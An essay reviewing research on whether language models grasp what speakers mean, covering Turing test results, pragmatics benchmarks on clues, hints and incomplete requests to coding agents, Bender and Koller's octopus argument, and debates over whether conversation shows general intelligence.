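In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen published the results of a Turing test close to the original design, with 284 participants. Each judge chatted by text with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person. If judges couldn't tell the two apart, they would pick the program as the person half the time.

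| Program | Instructions | How often judges chose it as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Play a character | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Play a character | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Basic | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Basic | 36% |
| ELIZA | – | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Basic | 21% |

When GPT-4.5 played a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang, judges picked it as the human much more often than they picked the real human. GPT-4.5 clearly passed the test, and newer models have long since replaced both it and Llama 3.1.

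It is less clear what the pass measures. The same model lost most of its games without the character, although its grasp of English had not changed. ELIZA, a 1960s program that follows a few simple rules and understands nothing, won almost a quarter of the time, partly because it was so unlike what judges expected of modern AI. The judges mostly made small talk. Sperber thought friendly conversation seldom requires more than his two simpler strategies, so five minutes of it is an easy test of understanding.

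### Clues, hints and irony

*On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) uses a party game to measure understanding more exactly. A speaker sees a number on a scale between two opposites, such as hot (0) and cold (100), and gives a one- or two-word clue. A listener then guesses the number. One person's clue for 70 was "early winter", and other people guessed 76 on average. The study used 100 of these problems and recruited 708 people.

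As listeners, the largest models came close to human accuracy. The guesses of the best model in each family usually correlated above 0.9 with people's average guesses. But the models were overconfident, in that each model's guesses at a given clue clustered around one number, while people's varied a good deal.

The models did less well as speakers. When asked for a clue to 60 on a scale from short to long, Qwen3 32B offered "jeans", and people guessed 84 on average. When a person gave the clue "Hollywood movie", the average guess was 59. Across all the problems, people's guesses were off by an average of 9 points with human clues and about 15 with Qwen3's. The researchers then applied the Rational Speech Act model by having Qwen3 propose 32 clues, estimate how a listener would interpret each one, and favour those that pointed to the right number. This reduced the average error to about 12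 points.

The same method helped the best listeners little, perhaps because they had already learned what such clues usually mean. The study suggests that a system can learn much of pragmatics in advance but still benefits from explicit reasoning in some cases. Similarly, evidence suggests that people reason their way to a speaker's meaning only when their usual methods fail. The study's strongest models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now several generations old.

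Sieker and Zarrieß (2026), in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, also compared the two roles, using 14 models. In one task, a model chose between words such as "a" and "the" in a German story, as a speaker chooses between "a sun" and "the sun". In another, it judged whether someone else's choice was appropriate. Qwen-3-14B was 56 percentage points better at judging than at choosing. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest models in the study, always chose the right word but were 14 and 18 points less accurate as judges. A test of judgement alone may therefore overrate a weak model and underrate a strong one. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

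Hints are harder to understand than single words, partly because speakers can take them back. *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Bo, who asks Aya if there is anything to help with. Aya replies that Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks, which implies that Bo could do it. If Aya adds that Cai must have got round to it by now, she is no longer suggesting that Bo buy them. The researchers collected 271 such cases, and 90 people rated how likely the implied belief was with or without the second remark.

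GPT-5.4 Thinking and the other leading models in the study matched people at inferring "not all" from "some" and at recognising implied causes in newspaper articles. But models struggled to beat chance at interpreting hints from real conversations, and they were worse than people at noticing that a speaker had cancelled a hint. They could also often pick the right belief without seeing the remark or its context, so some of their successes depended on knowing what is usually true rather than on understanding what the speaker meant.

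The leading models did well on the 46 sentences with "some", which also came from real conversations. The poor result comes from 50 other remarks, some of which contain only faint hints. For example, "We're close to the golf course" is supposed to imply that the speakers play golf near their home. The models also had to answer "true" or "false", and GPT-5 was worse at that kind of judgement than at speaking. The result is a reason to doubt that models understand hints as well as people do, but it doesn't measure the gap precisely.

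In *DRInQ*, Arai and Ren (2026) kept the words of a question fixed while changing the situation around it, much as Sperber did with "It's late". They report that models are still unreliable when the meaning depends on combining social cues with the context. They suggest that people rarely write this kind of reasoning down, which would leave models with few examples to learn from.

Models do better on irony. *World model inspired sarcasm reasoning with large language model agents* (2025) reports that language models detect sarcasm in written text with high accuracy. But a reader can often recognise a sarcastic post by its exaggerated praise, without working out what the writer is complaining about, so detecting sarcasm takes less understanding than Sperber had in mind.

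### Requests that leave things out

A request is a good test of understanding because the listener has to act on it. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an AI agent to make her online checkout retry payments that time out. The records show that most of the timed-out payments went through, so an agent that does exactly what she says will charge customers twice. In 100 real sessions with programming agents, 56% of first requests left out something the task required. Users added useful requirements later, and the agent could have inferred 52% of them from the project.

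Liu and colleagues built 64 tasks of this kind, each with five requirements that an agent could discover from the project's files or by running experiments. The user's request covered at most two of them, and in 39% of the tasks it covered none. Eight leading models succeeded 53 to 67 percentage points less often with this request than with a complete description. The success rate of GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, fell by 53 points. Models did better when the researchers told them to treat the request as evidence of what the user needed, but still not as well as with a complete description. When agents failed, they had often fixed the case the user complained about but missed the rule behind it, or had never opened the record that would have shown them what was required.

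These failures are only partly failures to understand a speaker. The user hadn't thought of double charges, so in Grice's sense she can't have meant for the agent to prevent them. But she wanted a working shop, and her request was one step in a plan to get it, like "buy me a drink" in Harris's example. An agent has to recognise that purpose, which is a matter of pragmatics, and then work out what it requires, which is a novel problem. A low score doesn't show which step went wrong. Liu and colleagues also compared the models only with themselves, not with human programmers, who might also miss some of the requirements.

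An agent can ask when it isn't sure, but answering each question takes the user some effort. *iPrefBench* (2026) tests agents that carry out tasks on a phone, where they can infer some missing details from the user's history but get others only by asking. With an added clarification stage, agents succeeded more often but also asked more unnecessary questions. *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that when software requests were vague, further questions often stopped helping and sometimes made the results worse. A model trained to choose its questions did as well as GPT-5 while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1.

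Researchers have studied AI systems' reasoning more than their understanding of what people mean. In *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*, Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026) sorted 15,934 papers on language models from 2023 to 2025 by the abilities they examined. Reasoning was a direct subject of 21% of the papers. Pragmatics, which they treat as separate from reasoning and theory of mind, was not among the four most studied abilities. Published results also lag behind the technology, so GPT-6 Astra and its successors may do better than the models in these studies.

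### The octopus on the cable

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn what it means, however good its scores. By form they meant whatever one can observe of language, such as sounds or marks on a page. They defined meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, which are about something outside language. If $E$ is the set of expressions and $I$ the set of intents, then

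$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

Understanding an expression means recovering the intent that the speaker is using it to convey. The training data of a system that learns only from text contains expressions but not the intents behind them. Bender and Koller concluded that such a system cannot learn how the two are related.

Bender and Koller imagined two people, A and B, stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages by an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is good at finding patterns, and it learns to predict how B will reply. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It can keep up small talk. When A describes a catapult she has built for throwing coconuts, it can reply that this is a great idea, because B used to say such things. Then a bear attacks A, and she asks how to defend herself with the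 few sticks she has. Bender and Koller argued that the octopus couldn't help her, because it doesn't know what the words "bear" and "stick" refer to.

Bender and Koller accepted that the octopus might fool A for a long time, so passing the Turing test doesn't refute them. But they also expected systems trained only on text to fail at particular tasks. They gave GPT-2, a 2019 model, A's request for help against a bear, and got useless advice. GPT-2 also couldn't complete "three plus five equals", and they argued that no text-only system would manage such sums. GPT-3 was adding two-digit numbers within the year, and any current chatbot gives sensible advice about bears.

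One reply is that text contains more information about the world than the octopus story suggests. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues described a small network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The researchers could read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity, and when they altered that activity to represent a different position, its predictions changed to match. The network had learned something about what the moves described from form alone. However, an Othello board is much simpler to recover than a speaker's intention.

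Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that much of a word's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts, which text can teach. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued that a model's words might refer to things in the same way that a person's do when she uses a name she has only ever heard. She can refer to a long-dead mathematician because she is using his name as other people do. Bender and Koller could answer that she *intends* to use the name as others do, and that they dispute whether a model can intend anything.

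Their argument also applies less directly to current systems, which no longer learn from form alone. Developers train models on pictures, on people's ratings of their answers and on the results of running programs. These changes don't refute the original argument about models that learn only from form.

The later results therefore refute the predictions about what such systems could do, at least for arithmetic and advice, but not the claim about meaning, because a defender can always say that good advice about bears is another learned pattern. But if no behaviour could count against the claim, we can't use it to predict what a machine will fail to do. The difficulties with hints and incomplete requests are better evidence of a limitation, since a model that inferred the speaker's intent would get more of these right.

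### Those who think conversation was enough

Some people called language models generally intelligent years before any model could solve ARC-AGI-3. The AI researcher Abram Demski argued that GPT-4 was already AGI. In *Modern Transformers are AGI, and Human-Level*, Demski (2024) recalls that some researchers had long considered language "AI-complete", meaning that a machine that mastered it could do anything else too. He thinks they were right, but his evidence is the range of things models can do. He expects that a model will probably show at least middling competence at a task it has never trained on. In a separate comment, he claimed that GPT-4 did at least as well as a randomly chosen person on most tasks that can be set and completed in text.

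Demski therefore treats mastery of language as the route to general intelligence and success on new tasks as the proof of it. He partly agrees with the puzzle tradition, though he sets a lower standard than Chollet does. One reader replied that this was a reasonable use of the words but missed why human intelligence matters, which is that people can make technological progress without limit. Demski might answer that a random person can't do that alone either. The objection is therefore more about what humanity can do than about what makes one mind general.

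In their October 2023 essay *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, the AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that language models had achieved the most important parts of AGI. They compared the models to ENIAC, the 1945 computer, which was general-purpose although later machines were far better. They listed five ways in which the models were general: topics, tasks, kinds of input, languages, and the ability to take instructions. Understanding what people mean isn't listed separately and matters mainly to the last item, since a model that can follow an explanation of a new task doesn't need a developer to build a program for it. The results on incomplete requests challenge this part of the case most directly, because they show how much some models still depend on a full explanation.

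In *Nature* in February 2026, the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen argued that we should judge machines' general intelligence as we judge each other's, from "behaviour, conversation and problem-solving". According to Johnson, who reported on the article for their university, they set out three tiers of evidence. The first and least demanding includes basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second requires expert problem solving, such as a gold medal at an olympiad, and the third requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. They thought leading models had reached the first two.

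The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected on Daily Nous that behaviour can't define intelligence. In principle, an enormous table listing a suitable reply to every possible conversation would pass any typed test, but he thinks nobody would call the table intelligent. He argues that behaviour is good evidence of intelligence in humans because we already know that they have brains like ours and aren't looking up the answers. Legg and Hutter, however, accept that such a table could be intelligent. No actual model could be such a table, because there are far more possible conversations than it could store.

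Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, add evidence that people and models can reach the same answer differently. The two often agreed on how reliable a news source was, but when the evidence was thin, people tended to withhold judgement while models tended to answer confidently. This is a stronger objection than the look-up table because it concerns real systems, and it fits the overconfident guesses in the game of clues. Quattrociocchi and colleagues were less successful in predicting where models fall short. They held that proofs by AI mostly recombined known techniques and solved problems that were often obscure. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Faisal reports makes at least the claim about obscurity hard to maintain.

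### Why conversation came first

GPT-4 conversed fluently in 2023 and GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test in 2025, yet the best model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when the test came out in March 2026. The lag between the two abilities is only partly due to the test's date, since GPT-4o, which conversed well, solved only about 5% of the original coloured grids in 2024. Descartes expected a machine to fail at both conversation and unfamiliar tasks, but for a few years language models could converse while still failing at unfamiliar tasks.

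This surprised Demski as well. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a 2025 dialogue with Tsvi, a more sceptical researcher, he said he had expected such fluency to come with much more "actual understanding". He found that a model could explain category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, as well as a textbook could, but made basic mistakes when he asked it to apply the theory to something new. Tsvi concluded that fluent conversation takes less general intelligence than people had assumed. If so, conversation can be a poor sign of general intelligence in machines even if it is an excellent one in people.

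The order in which developers trained the models may explain most of the gap. As Demski describes it, they first trained models to predict human writing, then used people's ratings to make the answers more helpful. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first leading model trained extensively on problems whose answers a computer could check, and scores on puzzles rose soon afterwards. Human writing contains many examples of people replying to one another, but few records of anyone working out the rules of an unknown game by pressing keys. A model trained in a different order might have learned to solve puzzles first.

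Among earlier machines, Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess but couldn't discuss the game with him, and the program that passed IQ tests couldn't hold a conversation. Machines can evidently do well at either puzzles or conversation while doing poorly at most of the other. This doesn't show that people rely on separate abilities for the two. It is weaker evidence for that than a stroke patient who loses one ability and keeps the other, because the stroke damaged a mind that already had both, while developers choose what to build.

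The comparison also depends on what counts as understanding. AI systems could make small talk early on, but in 2026 good models still missed hints in real conversations and handled incomplete requests badly. GPT-5.6 Sol, which lost 53 points when users left details out of their requests, also did badly on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness. The more demanding kinds of understanding may not have come before problem solving.

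Liu and colleagues' tasks would be worth repeating with GPT-6 Astra, which mastered the games two months after Sol's release. If Astra also handled incomplete requests without special training on them, that would suggest that working out a game's goal and working out what a user needs draw on the same ability. If it still needed a full description, the two abilities would seem separate, at least in this kind of machine.
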